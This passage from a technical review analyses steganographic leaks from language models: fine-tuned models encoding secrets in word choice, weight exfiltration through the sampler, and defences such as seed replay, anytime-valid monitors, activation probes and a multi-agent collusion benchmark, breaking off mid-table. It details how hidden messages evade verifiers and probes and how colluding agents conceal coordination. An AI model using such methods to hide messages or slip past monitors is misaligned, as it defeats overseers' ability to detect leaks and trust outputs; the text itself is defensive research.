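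That is 40 times the published figure, and it still favors the attacker. The top two tokens take 0.8 of the probability, so at most 200 others can have a probability of 0.001 or more, and at least 822 of the 1,024 buckets contain no token that likely. The average over all buckets is therefore at least 0.8 nats per token.

Greedy decoding also hides how often the fine-tuned model would miss the required token under ordinary sampling. In the published example, the model gives that token and one other a probability of about 0.4 each, so sampling at temperature 1 would produce the required token only about 40 per cent of the time.

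The second bound says that perplexity is at least $2^{(n-1)/n}$, which stays below 2 however many bits each token carries. This is the fine-tuned model's perplexity on the base model's most likely token, and it is lowest when the fine-tuned model splits the probability evenly between that token and the required one. A warden would instead measure the perplexity of the fine-tuned model's text under the base model, as Westphal and colleagues did in their experiments. The bound therefore does not show that large payloads would have little effect on the perplexity a warden measures.

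In that direction there is a simple bound, and it is far less comfortable for the attacker. A token from bucket $B_b$ can't have a higher probability than the whole bucket, so its surprisal under the base model is at least $-\ln P(B_b)$. If the payload makes all the buckets equally likely, the average is

$$\frac1n\sum_{b=1}^{n}-\ln P(B_b)\;\ge\;-\ln\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{b=1}^{n}P(B_b)\Bigr)=\ln n$$

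Text that reliably carries 10 fresh bits per token therefore has a perplexity of at least 1,024 under the base model. Ordinary output of Llama-2-7b in Yan and Murawaki's tests had about 3.6 bits of entropy per token, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 12, so a leak of 10 bits per token would be obvious. At one bit per token, the rate the experiments used, the minimum perplexity is 2, which ordinary text exceeds anyway. So the argument that perplexity can't catch a leak holds at that rate, but not at the 10 bits per token in the example.

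### Comparing the model with itself

The same inequality suggests a better test for someone who has the weights. If a model puts all of its probability in the required bucket, its next-token distribution diverges from the base by at least $-\ln P(B_b)$, which averages at least 0.69 nats per token for two buckets. With mixed training data, 15 of 16 configurations still got between 94 and 99 per cent of the bits right at a temperature of 0.7, so the trained models must have moved most of the probability into the required bucket. At 96 per cent accuracy with balanced bits, the divergence at that temperature is at least 0.5 nats.

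These shifts can cancel out in text produced with many different secrets. Only someone who knows what was in the prompt can see them, and a defender who runs the model can choose the prompt.

The defender could, for instance, give the model two prompts that differ only in the key and compare its next-token distributions after the same opening words. In ASCII, "a" is 01100001 and "z" is 01111010, so a *TrojanStego* model should favour even tokens at the fourth position if the key is "aaaa" and odd tokens if it is "zzzz". An honest model told never to mention the key should show little difference between the two. This test requires neither the bucket table nor the base model, but the defender has to guess what kind of secret triggers the leak and in what sort of prompt. The guess matters because most of the models that Westphal and colleagues trained on *TrojanStego*-style prompts never reproduced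 a complete secret on summarisation prompts, and none did so more than 5 per cent of the time.

### Payload recoverability

A defender who finds such a dependence would like to read the message as well. Westphal and colleagues define payload recoverability as the accuracy of the best classifier that lacks the key:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{bucket}}=\max_{h}\ \text{Acc}\bigl(h(O),\mathbf b\bigr)$$

Here $O$ is the sequence of output tokens, $\mathbf b$ the hidden bits and $h$ any classifier in some family. If $\mathcal R_{\text{bucket}}$ is 50 per cent, the analyst is guessing. $\mathcal R_{\text{secret}}$ measures how accurately the analyst can recover the secret from the inferred bits.

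Token parity fails on both counts. Its bucket table is just the rule "divide the ID by two and keep the remainder", and ASCII is public, so classifiers recovered everything. An analyst could even do without a classifier, by decoding the first 32 tokens of any suspicious text by parity and checking whether four lowercase letters come out. If odd and even tokens are about equally common in clean text, this would happen by chance with a probability of $(26/256)^4$, or once in about 9,400 texts. By Meier and colleagues' figures, the check would catch at least half of the compromised Llama's replies. Encrypting the payload would defeat it, but the network would then have to learn to encrypt.

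The embedding-based scheme sorts tokens into buckets using a direction in embedding space instead of parity. A random seed fixes a vector $\mathbf v$, and a token with embedding $\mathbf e_t$ goes into bucket 1 if $\mathbf e_t\cdot\mathbf v$ is above the median for the vocabulary and into bucket 0 otherwise. Only someone with the seed knows the direction. The models also learned this code more easily than the parity code. On *TrojanStego*-style prompts, exact recovery by the intended receiver rose from 17 to 30 per cent for Llama with LoRA and from 24 to 43 per cent for Ministral.

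Recoverability fell, but it is defined by the best classifier, and the experiment shows only that four particular classifiers did worse. Those that used embeddings received only 50 summary numbers per token instead of several thousand, which discards much of the information that a random direction depends on. The seed also fixes each token's bucket permanently, so an analyst with the labelled examples used to train these classifiers could record which bit each common word carried. With a few thousand replies, the analyst could probably recover much of the hidden text this way. An analyst who chooses the secrets and guesses that the letters are in ASCII can also produce the labels.

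In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) still consider this kind of leak hard to detect from outputs, and instead look for it with probes on the model's activations.

### Replaying the random numbers

When the sampler encodes the message, the model's weights are unchanged, so comparing the model with a reference copy won't reveal the encoding. If the scheme also preserves the model's output distribution exactly, no test on the text alone can detect it. An overseer who knows which random numbers the sampler should have used can test the individual sample as well as the distribution it came from, which makes detection much easier.

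In the toy model, the recorded seed gives 0.72 for the next step, which falls in B's interval (0.6 to 0.9), so an honest sampler must emit B. A sender who replaces this number with encrypted bits might get 0.41 and emit A. The model produces A 60 per cent of the time, so an A is not suspicious in itself, but it is the wrong token for this seed. Two independent draws from the toy model agree with a probability of $0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=0.46$, so a ten-token text driven by a payload would match the replay at every token only about once in 2,400 times. The proofs of perfect security average over all the random numbers the sampler might have drawn, so they do not cover a warden who holds the seed and can check the output against the one correct text.

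Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) build a defence on this idea in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They assume that an attacker controls the server running a company's model and wants to smuggle out the weights inside ordinary replies to an accomplice posing as a customer. A gateway logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate, isolated server rechecks a random selection with trusted code and a trusted copy of the weights.

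The verifier feeds the prompt and the logged reply through the network in a single pass, which gives the next-token distribution at every position, and works out which token the seed selects at each. If it generated the text afresh instead, the two texts would diverge after one mismatch and every later comparison would be meaningless. Processing existing text is also several times faster than generating it. The verifier needs to check only a small sample. A terabyte of text a day, in two-kilobyte messages, is 500 million messages. If 1 per cent of them carry stolen data, a sample of 0.02 per cent of the traffic would include about 1,000 bad messages a day.

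The design depends on the attacker being unable to alter the logs, corrupt the verifier, predict which replies the verifier will select, or send data by another route, such as the timing of the replies. The compromised server must also not be free to choose the seed, since it could try many seeds and keep one whose honest output happened to encode the bits it wanted to send. The weights must be uncompromised too, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude attacks in which leaking is the model's intended behaviour. A *TrojanStego* model would pass the replay, because the trusted copy would be the same compromised model and would produce the same tokens.

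### Numerical noise

If arithmetic were exact, one token that differed from the reference copy's would show that the provider had not followed the agreed procedure. But computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order depends on how many other requests the hardware is serving. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats verification as a choice between two hypotheses: either harmless noise explains every discrepancy, or the provider departed from the procedure.

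Most of the discrepancies come from near-ties. Many servers sample with the Gumbel-max method, which adds a random number $g_i$ from the seed to each token's score and emits the winner:

$$y=\arg\max_i\,\{l_i/T+g_i\}$$

The random numbers follow a distribution that makes each token win with exactly its probability under the model. A tiny error can reverse the order of the two highest totals if they are 3.141 and 3.140, but almost never if they are 3.1 and 1.2. The verifier can therefore score a token by how far its total falls below the prescribed winner's. Rinberg and colleagues use this gap to estimate the likelihood that noise caused the swap, and call the token safe if the estimate is above a threshold. They call other tokens suspicious if they rank near the top of the model's raw scores and dangerous if they don't. They added the rank because the likelihood estimate is imperfect. For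 one Qwen model, it gave the worst possible score to about 0.1 per cent of honestly sampled tokens.

### How much can still leak

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to choose among tokens the verifier accepts. If it accepts four tokens at a position, he can convey at most $\log_2 4=2$ bits there, and if it accepts only one, he can convey nothing. Rinberg and colleagues add up these limits over replies to 500 prompts to bound the leak without guessing the attacker's method. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the bound was below 0.5 per cent of what he could send without verification. They describe this as a slowdown of more than 200 times, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

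That comparison starts with an attacker who fills all of a company's outgoing traffic, 1,000 gigabytes a day, with model weights. Crude filters would stop him long before he sent that much. An attacker who has to write fluent text can already send only a few bits per token, so verification slows him by a much smaller factor.

The false-positive rate is unclear because the abstract puts it below $10^{-2}$, or 1 per cent, while the list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$ per cent, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the classification does, a clean reply of 500 tokens would produce at least one false alarm about 5 per cent of the time at the lower rate and almost every time at 1 per cent.

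The leak should be smaller if the accomplice doesn't know the seed. In their experiments, noise left the next token undecided at only about 2 per cent of positions. If each of these positions has two options, one of their theorems limits a computationally bounded attacker to little more than 0.02 bits per token. Another theorem, which requires stricter conditions, is meant to give a tighter limit, but its printed formula gives 0.86 bits for the same values, so it presumably contains a mistake.

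### Pooling evidence over many replies

Rinberg and colleagues do not settle how to combine the scores of many tokens into an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show why this is difficult. On four open models, honest replays differed from the original on 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens, and 41 to 87 per cent of honest replies contained at least one mismatch. An alarm set to sound at the first dangerous token went off for at least 98 per cent of the clean streams of 250 replies.

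Their alternative counts replies instead of tokens. A reply counts if it has a mismatch at a position where the winner led by more than a given margin. The method uses 125 trusted replies to set a cautious upper limit $q$ on how often an honest server produces such replies. The monitor then, in effect, places a series of bets that the server is dishonest. It starts with a stake of 1 and after each reply multiplies the stake by $1+\lambda(A-q)$, where $A$ is 1 if the reply counts and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, fixed in advance from earlier replies.

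With $q=0.1$ and $\lambda=2$, a reply with a mismatch multiplies the stake by 2.8, and a clean reply multiplies it by 0.8. An honest server produces mismatches in at most a tenth of its replies, so on average the stake doesn't grow ($0.1\times2.8+0.9\times0.8=1$). If half of the replies contain a mismatch, the stake passes 200 after about 13 replies. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues keep a separate stake for each of seven margins and raise an alarm when the average stake reaches 200. If the prompts and hardware stay as they were during calibration, an honest server has at most a 1 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

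They tested two attackers who both encode messages in the sampler. The first can't see the seed and chooses among tokens that the model rates about equally, encoding 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. He can't tell where the seed leaves the top tokens nearly tied, so many of his mismatches have wide margins. The monitor caught him in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. The first-dangerous-token alarm never caught him, because his tokens all rank high in the model's raw scores.

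The second attacker knows the seed and deviates only where noise could have caused the same deviation. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected this attacker in every stream at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies, but in only 5.6 per cent of streams at 0.010. On two models with noisier honest replays, it detected the attacker in at most 1.7 per cent of streams, even at 0.03 to 0.05 bits per token. The monitor raised no alarms on clean streams. However, the 1,000 streams per setting all reuse the same 250 replies, so they provide little evidence of how the figures would vary in a new deployment.

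Seed replay thus restricts the attacker to hiding messages in the randomness of the hardware's rounding, which gives him much less room than the randomness in the model's choice of words. If he knew how the rounding noise behaves and imitated it exactly, the replay would give no evidence against him, for the same reason that a text test gives none against an exact scheme. At 0.03 bits per token and four bytes of text per token, sending out a terabyte of weights would take nearly three years at a terabyte of text a day. But a 128-bit key needs only about 4,200 tokens, or some 15 replies of the length in these experiments.

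Rinberg and colleagues suggest reducing the noise. When several tokens are nearly tied, the server could follow a fixed rule, such as choosing the first in alphabetical order, so that the verifier would expect only one token there.

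## Recovering a secret from a fine-tuned model's activations

Replaying a model's random numbers can't expose a leak that was already in the weights when the overseer made the trusted copy. Meier and colleagues built such leaks by fine-tuning a model to encode a secret from its prompt in its choice of words. In January 2026, Westphal and colleagues proposed looking for the secret in the model's activations. The defender needs the fine-tuned model's weights, the original model and control over the prompts, but not the attacker's key. The method doesn't help when the sampler encodes the secret.

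### Planting secrets

Westphal and colleagues drew 1,000 random four-letter strings and attached each to one of five short instructions, such as a request for a short story. The test prompts followed the format each model had seen in training. Some models had learned to leak the secret from prompts that ended with a line like "secret: abcd", and others from prompts with a standing instruction never to mention the key. For each prompt, the model wrote 32 tokens, one for each hidden bit, always choosing the most likely token. At each of these positions, the researchers recorded the hidden state, the list of activations that a layer passes on, at four layers spaced evenly through the network.

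They fitted probes on 800 of the samples, tested them on the other 200, and repeated the procedure with the base model. Since the secret is in the prompt, even the base model's activations contain some trace of it, so the evidence for a leak is the difference between the two models' probe scores.

Because the defender chooses the secrets, they know the right answer for every example. They can therefore use the probe to measure how strongly the activations depend on the particular secret, even if the model's text looks normal when averaged over many secrets.

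The defender in these experiments also knew the format that triggers the leak, which a real defender would have to guess. The experiments used instructions unlike those in training, and such a change sometimes stopped the leak. On general instructions from Stanford's Alpaca dataset, the models sent the complete secret in between 0 and 61 per cent of replies. Finding nothing when probing a model on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence about how it behaves on another.

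### Predicting the bits when the code is known

A defender who has worked out the attacker's code knows which bit each token should carry for each planted secret. He can then train a separate probe for every position. Westphal and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a linear probe's score into a probability:

$$\Pr(b_i=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf h_i+c_i)}}$$

Here $b_i$ is the bit at position $i$, $\mathbf h_i$ is the hidden state there, and the weights $\mathbf w_i$ and the constant $c_i$ are estimated from the training samples. With 32 positions and four layers, there are 128 probes per model.

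In the intermediate layers, the probes generally did about as well on the base models as on the fine-tuned ones. In the final layer, accuracy rose to between 95 and 100 per cent for the fine-tuned models but stayed at around 60 per cent for the base models. The models that used embeddings both to turn letters into bits and to sort tokens into buckets did not show this jump. Ministral-8B was also harder to detect after full fine-tuning than after LoRA.

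The 60 per cent figure is puzzling because always guessing the more common value of each bit, without using the activations, would be right 71 per cent of the time. That baseline is high because every lowercase letter in ASCII begins with 011, so 12 of the 32 bits are the same for every secret. Westphal and colleagues presumably left these constant bits out of the average. On the other 20 bits, the same guessing is right 54 per cent of the time, so the base model's activations would add only a few points.

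### Predicting the secret when the code is unknown

A defender who doesn't know the code can try to predict the secret directly. To do this, Westphal and colleagues represented each secret by joining the embeddings of its four letters into one long vector. They compressed this vector to 128 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the examples vary most. The probe has to predict the resulting vector, $\phi(S)$.

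The input consists of the hidden states at all 32 positions, also joined together. For Llama-3.1-8B this is $32\times4{,}096=131{,}072$ numbers per sample, which PCA reduces to 256. Ridge regression then finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_n\lVert\phi(S_n)-W\mathbf r_n\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf r_n$ is the compressed input for sample $n$. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the 800 training samples.

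The score is the average cosine similarity between the predicted and true vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, a prediction of (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a true vector of (1, 0).

The fine-tuned models generally scored higher than their base models, again mainly in the final layer, but the gap was smaller than for the bit probes. Westphal and colleagues say this method succeeded in all cases, but they also report a less clear separation for the fully fine-tuned Ministral, which scored below its base model in a masked version of the experiment.

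This second method requires less knowledge than the first, but the defender still has to know what the secrets look like and where in the reply the model encodes them. Here the secrets had four letters and the hidden message filled the first 32 tokens. Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that testing such short secrets establishes feasibility but not performance at realistic payload sizes.

### Masking the output

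The masked version was a control to test whether the probes were detecting something inside the model or only a message that anyone with the code could read in the text. Before training, Westphal and colleagues scrambled the bits of each secret with a mask, a second string of 32 bits. Where the mask has a 1, the secret's bit flips, so 0110 with the mask 1010 becomes 1100. The mask depends on the secret, because each of its bits is set by which side of a random plane one of the secret's letters falls on in embedding space.

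The models learned to send the masked bits. Westphal and colleagues argue that nobody can decode such a message from the text, because removing the mask requires already knowing the secret. If the probes still distinguish the fine-tuned model from its base, the evidence would have to come from the activations alone.

All results in the table use embedding-based buckets. "Bits" is the accuracy of the bit probes in per cent, and "cosine" is the score for predicting the secret.

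| Letter code before masking | Measure | Llama base | Llama LoRA | Llama full | Ministral base | Ministral LoRA | Ministral full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | Bits | 67 | 99 | 97 | 64 | 99 | 72 |
| ASCII | Cosine | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Embedding | Bits | 61 | 63 | 64 | 60 | 66 | 59 |
| Embedding | Cosine | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

Westphal and colleagues counted a detection when the fine-tuned model's 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above the base model's. By that standard, the bit probes detected three of the eight fine-tuned models. The cosine score was higher than the base model's in all but the two fully fine-tuned Ministrals. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so these scores show that the activations contain information about the secret, but not that a defender could recover its letters.

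Someone who knew the dividing planes could usually decode the output, so the claim that it can't be decoded is too strong. There are only 456,976 four-letter secrets, so he could compute the masked string for each, store the results in a table and look up the string he extracts from a reply. Since there are about 4.3 billion 32-bit strings, few secrets should share one. The masked text therefore still contains nearly everything needed to identify the secret, though it is harder to read without the planes. The control shows that a probe can work where text classifiers without the key do poorly, but not whether the activations contain any trace that the text lacks.

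### The follow-up on five models

In June 2026, *Now You (Still) See Me*, by Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, tested the second method on five open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each secret was four printable ASCII characters, which allows about 81 million possibilities, 178 times as many as before. The encoding was again in the weights and used buckets based on embeddings. Half of the training examples carried hidden messages, a quarter were mathematics problems and a quarter were ordinary instructions. Training stopped soon after the models could send half of the secrets in full on new prompts.

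They tried two kinds of probe. One was ridge regression, and the other was a small two-layer network with 256 units in its hidden layer, which can pick up relationships that a weighted sum can't. For each tracked layer $\ell$, they computed

$$q_\ell=\text{average of }\bigl|\cos\bigl(f_\ell(R_\ell),\phi(S)\bigr)\bigr|$$

where $R_\ell$ stands for the hidden states and $f_\ell$ for the probe. They then fitted probes to the base model many times and set the threshold for each layer at the value that only 5 per cent of the base model's scores exceeded. They flagged a model only if it exceeded the threshold at every tracked layer. By default these were the layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, and the last one.

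| Model | Complete secrets sent | Ridge probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | flagged | flagged |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | flagged | missed |
| Ministral-8B | 61.5% | flagged | flagged |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.5% | missed | flagged |
| Phi-4-14B | 37.5% | flagged | flagged |

Each probe detected the leak in four of the five models, and together they detected all five. Mixed training had limited the average drop on six benchmarks to between 0.8 and 6.4 percentage points, but the probes still detected the leaks. The two misses also show that a more flexible probe can do worse than ridge regression at finding a simple pattern, because it has more weights to fit with the same number of samples.

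### What the 5 per cent threshold covers

The threshold limits how often the procedure would flag an unmodified base model. A bank that downloads a fine-tuned summariser needs to know how often the procedure would flag one with no hidden message, and neither the January nor the June experiments included such a model.

Fine-tuning for a legitimate purpose could easily raise the score. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model to repeat order numbers accurately. The model has to keep the order number from the prompt available while it writes, so a probe might find it more easily than in the base model. The defender could conclude from the higher score that the model has learned to copy strings, which may be what the company intended.

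One useful control would be a model fine-tuned on the same prompts, secrets included, but with ordinary replies that hide nothing. If its score rose as much as the leaking model's, the probes would be responding to training on that kind of prompt. A second control could be trained to use such strings openly. Without these comparisons, the results show that probes can separate leaking models from their bases, but they don't give a false-positive rate for the models a defender would check.

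Westphal, Douglas and colleagues say they chose a strict rule because false alarms about benign fine-tuned models are harmful. That is a sensible reason, but only a test on such models could show whether the rule limits false alarms.

### How much the every-layer rule decides

The test flags a model only if its scores exceed the thresholds at all four layers, which makes the actual false-positive rate uncertain even for base models. If the layers' scores varied independently, a base model would exceed all four 5 per cent thresholds only about six times in a million. If the scores always rose and fell together, it would do so 5 per cent of the time. The actual rate is somewhere between these figures, because the layers process the same text. Flagging a model when any one layer exceeded its threshold could raise the rate to about 19 per cent.

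The every-layer rule also makes leaks easier to miss. If a leaking model had a 90 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold at each layer, and the layers were independent, it would exceed all four only 66 per cent of the time. The January results suggest the excess is small in the intermediate layers and large at the end. Westphal and colleagues likewise say in their plain-language summary that the leak is especially visible in the later layers. The rule can therefore miss a leak that is clear in the later layers because the excess in the intermediate layers is too small.

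This may explain the two misses in the table. The June models' scores exceeded the base by the most at the final tracked layer, so a rule based on that layer alone might have flagged Llama with the two-layer probe and Qwen3-14B with the ridge probe. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues mention flagging on any layer or on a majority of layers as alternatives, but they use the strict rule for all their verdicts.

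After further training, neither kind of probe detected any of the five models, although the models continued to leak. This result also depends on the detection rule. A model passes if it falls within the base model's range at just one of its four layers, so it could pass while scoring well above the base at the other three. A two-layer probe with a very wide hidden layer detected Phi-4-14B again, but extra width made little difference on the other models.

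### Prompts from one template

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues restored detection by replacing the varied requests with a single template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", and changing only the words in the gaps. This varied the topic while keeping the phrasing the same.

They start from the fact that people can make the same request in many ways. "Can you help me fix my bike?" and "My bike is broken, any ideas?" have nearly the same content but different wording, and the wording affects the activations too. A model that has to send a secret without making it visible in its activations could combine it with this incidental variation.

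A small example shows why that would defeat a probe. Let $s$ be a secret bit, and let $w$ be 1 if the request is a question and 0 if it is a statement. Suppose one part of the network stores $m$, which is 0 if $s$ and $w$ are equal and 1 if they differ:

| Secret $s$ | Wording $w$ | Stored value $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If questions and statements are equally common, neither $m$ nor $w$ alone gives any information about $s$, but together they determine it. Information theorists call this synergy. A linear probe fails even when given both numbers, because no weighted sum of $m$ and $w$ separates the rows where $s$ is 1 from those where it is 0. A two-layer network can learn the rule in this small case, but it would need far more examples if the secret were combined with many features of the wording.

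If every prompt is a question, $w$ is always 1 and $m$ is always the opposite of $s$, so a linear probe can easily recover the secret from $m$.

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They split the model's internal state into a part $W$ that depends only on the wording and a part $M$ that contains everything else. Let $S$ be the secret and $C$ the content. They assume that the two parts together determine the output, and that the output identifies the secret to within $\delta$ bits of remaining uncertainty. Writing $H$ for entropy and $I$ for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, the result is

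$$I(S;M\mid C)\;\ge\;H(S\mid C)-H(W\mid M,C)-\delta$$

By definition, the left side is $H(S\mid C)-H(S\mid M,C)$. Someone who has $M$ and $C$ could obtain $S$ by first learning $W$, which takes $H(W\mid M,C)$ bits, and then resolving the remaining uncertainty about $S$, which is at most $\delta$ bits. Therefore $H(S\mid M,C)\le H(W\mid M,C)+\delta$.

A random string of four printable characters has about 26.3 bits of entropy. If the wording can supply only 10 bits and $\delta$ is 1, then $M$ must contain at least 15.3 bits about the secret. If the wording can supply 26 bits, the right side is negative and the theorem gives no useful lower bound. A fixed template is meant to keep the wording term small.

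### The sweep from 250 to 2,000 prompts

To test the prediction, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues assembled batches of 2,000 prompts. They started with 250 prompts from one template and 1,750 varied ones, then raised the number of template prompts in steps of 250 until the whole batch came from the template. They repeated this with three templates. At each step they fitted new probes to the leaking model and the base model and tested them on a fifth of the batch.

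The leaking models' scores rose as the share of template prompts grew, and they separated from the base models' scores in all five cases, with both kinds of probe. The models still leaked on the template prompts, sending between 52 and 77 per cent of secrets in full, compared with 58 to 79 per cent on varied prompts. Phi-4-14B had the largest drop, from 58.2 to 52.3 per cent.

These results fit the theory, but the theorem guarantees only that $M$ contains information about the secret, not that a linear or two-layer probe can extract it from 1,600 training samples. The template removes variation in phrasing but not in topic, and a secret combined with the topic could be just as hard for a probe to read. Splitting the internal state into two parts is also an idealisation. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that even a base model's hidden states, strictly speaking, determine the whole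 prompt, including the secret, but they assume that this trace is too weak to matter.

There is also a simpler explanation, in which the wording is merely noise. Suppose one activation equals $a\cdot s$ plus random variation due to wording, with $s$ being $+1$ or $-1$. Let $a$ be 0.05 in the leaking model and 0.01 in the base model. The table gives the correlation between the activation and the secret:

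| Standard deviation due to wording | Leaking model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

With 400 test prompts, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gap in the first row would be easy to miss, while the gap in the second is obvious. In the third row, where the wording never varies, the secret can be recovered even from the base model. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues similarly found that a good deal of the secret could be recovered from base models when they kept the entire prompt fixed and changed only the secret. Every sweep therefore needs a base-model curve, since a high score alone could come from the choice of prompts.

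The compression step would strengthen this effect. PCA keeps the 256 directions with the most variation. Most of those directions probably reflect topic and phrasing when the prompts vary, but more of them could reflect the secret when the prompts share one template.

A larger sample of varied prompts would help distinguish the two explanations. With enough examples, a linear probe should find the secret if wording is only noise, but it would keep failing if the secret is combined with the wording, as in the example of $s$ and $w$. The template helps in either case, but which explanation is correct affects how far a defender can rely on it with other kinds of secret.

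The January experiment already came close to using fixed prompts, since it had only five instructions and about 200 secrets shared each one. The same instructions appeared in both the training and test samples. Some of January's clear separation may therefore have come from the small set of prompts, which makes its scores hard to compare with those from June's varied prompts.

The template defence has so far been tested only on models that Westphal, Douglas and colleagues made before they developed it, and they caution that they studied a single scenario in detail. An attacker who expected a template test might prepare for it, and the June experiments do not measure how well the defence would then work. A defender could write a new template for every audit, which would at least prevent an attacker from preparing for one particular sentence.

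### Does a final-layer probe add anything to reading the output?

The detection signal is strongest in the final layer, but that layer is also the closest to the text. The network rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for each possible next token. If a model favours tokens from one bucket, this preference must be present in the final hidden state, because that state determines the probabilities.

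The bit probes add little for a defender who knows the code, because he can look up each token in the bucket table, as the attacker does. For nearly all of Westphal and colleagues' models with mixed training, this lookup recovered at least 94 per cent of the bits, about as many as the probes recovered in their successful cases. The lookup can also work where the probes fail. The bit probes did not show their usual jump for models that used embeddings for both steps of the code, but one such model, a Llama trained with LoRA, sent the complete secret in 45 per cent of replies to the Alpaca instructions. If errors were independent, about 97.5 per cent of its bits would have been correct.

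A defender who runs the model has an advantage over the attacker because he has the original tokens. The attacker has to split the published text into tokens again and may get different ones. When Westphal and colleagues did this with Wikipedia passages and Llama's tokenizer, 7.3 per cent of positions changed bucket under the parity code and 0.45 per cent under the embedding code.

If the defender doesn't know the code, they can't look up tokens, and a probe on hidden states might be more useful. The fair comparison is a text-only probe that applies the same ridge regression, with the same planted secrets, to the embeddings of the 32 tokens the model wrote. If the text-only probe scored as well, the defender wouldn't need the activations. In the January experiments, the closest equivalents were classifiers that tried to recover the payload from text, but they predicted bits and then letters,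 so their accuracies can't be compared with cosine scores.

The final hidden state contains more than the chosen token, since it gives the probabilities of all the tokens the model might have chosen. A defender with the weights can compare these probabilities directly for two planted secrets. This should work particularly well on the June models that the probes missed, which still sent between 98.2 and 99.1 per cent of their bits correctly on varied prompts. In the January tests, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed bit accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, so the models put most of the probability on tokens in the correct bucket. If the same holds for the June models, changing one bit of the secret should move around 97 per cent of the probability to the other bucket at the corresponding position.

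A probe on an early layer may not provide evidence beyond the text, even though the network has not yet settled on the next word there, because the probe could be picking up the message from tokens already written. Every layer processes those tokens. By the tenth token of a leaking reply, the preceding nine have spelled out nine bits of the secret, and the hidden states reflect them even near the start of the network.

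To tell whether a signal comes from the leaking model's own computation or from the prompt and text, a defender could run that model's replies through the base model with the same prompts and probe the base model's activations. Any signal found there must come from the prompt or the text, so only a higher score in the leaking model would indicate a trace in its own computation. In January, each model wrote its own replies, so the comparison did not separate the two sources. In June, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues calibrated at least some thresholds by running the base model over existing text. If that text came from the leaking models, their results already include part of this control, but they don't specify the text's source when describing the calibration.

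## Probes for the intent to encode or decode

The probes in the previous section targeted a particular secret, so the defender had to plant secrets and know roughly what they looked like. Other researchers train probes to detect whether a model is hiding or extracting a message, whatever the message is. If encoding produces similar activations under many different codes, one probe could detect codes nobody has seen before.

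A probe for intent might work even when the text has the same statistics as ordinary output. For example, if an agent calls an outside program that hides a message with a distribution-preserving scheme, the agent's activations may reflect the decision to use the program. If someone has altered the sampler without the agent's involvement, the agent has made no such decision, so the probe has nothing to detect.

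Training a probe requires examples of models that are encoding and models that aren't. Researchers have mostly labelled a model as encoding if it had been told to encode, given a secret role or fine-tuned on a cipher. A probe can learn anything that separates the two groups of examples, including the wording of an instruction, so a high score doesn't prove that the probe detects encoding.

### Secret teams in NARCBench

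*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark in which four AI agents work on a task and two of them may be secretly working together. In the 50 training scenarios, the agents sit on a committee that votes between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In a collusion run, two agents are told to push the worse option, and agree on tactics in a private channel before the public debate. In a control run, all four are honest. The colluders conceal their motive, but they don't hide messages in what they say to the committee.

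The detector has access to every agent's activations. Positive examples are colluders from runs where both colluders voted for their target and their messages showed coordination. A logistic regression trained on colluders and honest agents gives a direction $\mathbf d$. Agent $j$'s score is $s_j=\mathbf z_j\cdot\mathbf d$, where $\mathbf z_j$ is the agent's standardised activations at the end of its public messages.

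Rose and colleagues then combine the agents' scores in several ways. If the scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the simplest method takes the highest, 2.1. Another subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 1.7. If one honest agent happened to score 2.1 and the others 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the highest score would be the same, but the difference would be only 1.05. A small classifier can also combine this difference with the mean, variance and range of the scores.

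The other two methods use the full activations. One concatenates the four agents' activations in order of score and trains a classifier on the result. The other does not use $\mathbf d$. It measures the average cosine similarity between agents and treats low similarity as suspicious.

With Qwen3-32B, all five methods had an AUROC of 1.00 on committees from fields left out of training. Rose and colleagues then applied the same probe, without retraining, to six new kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting, and to a blackjack game with hidden signals. They published these results in April 2026 and later revised them. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-32B, with a final column for collusion that nobody had instructed:

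| Method | New tasks, April | New tasks, revised | Blackjack, April | Blackjack, revised | Uninstructed collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
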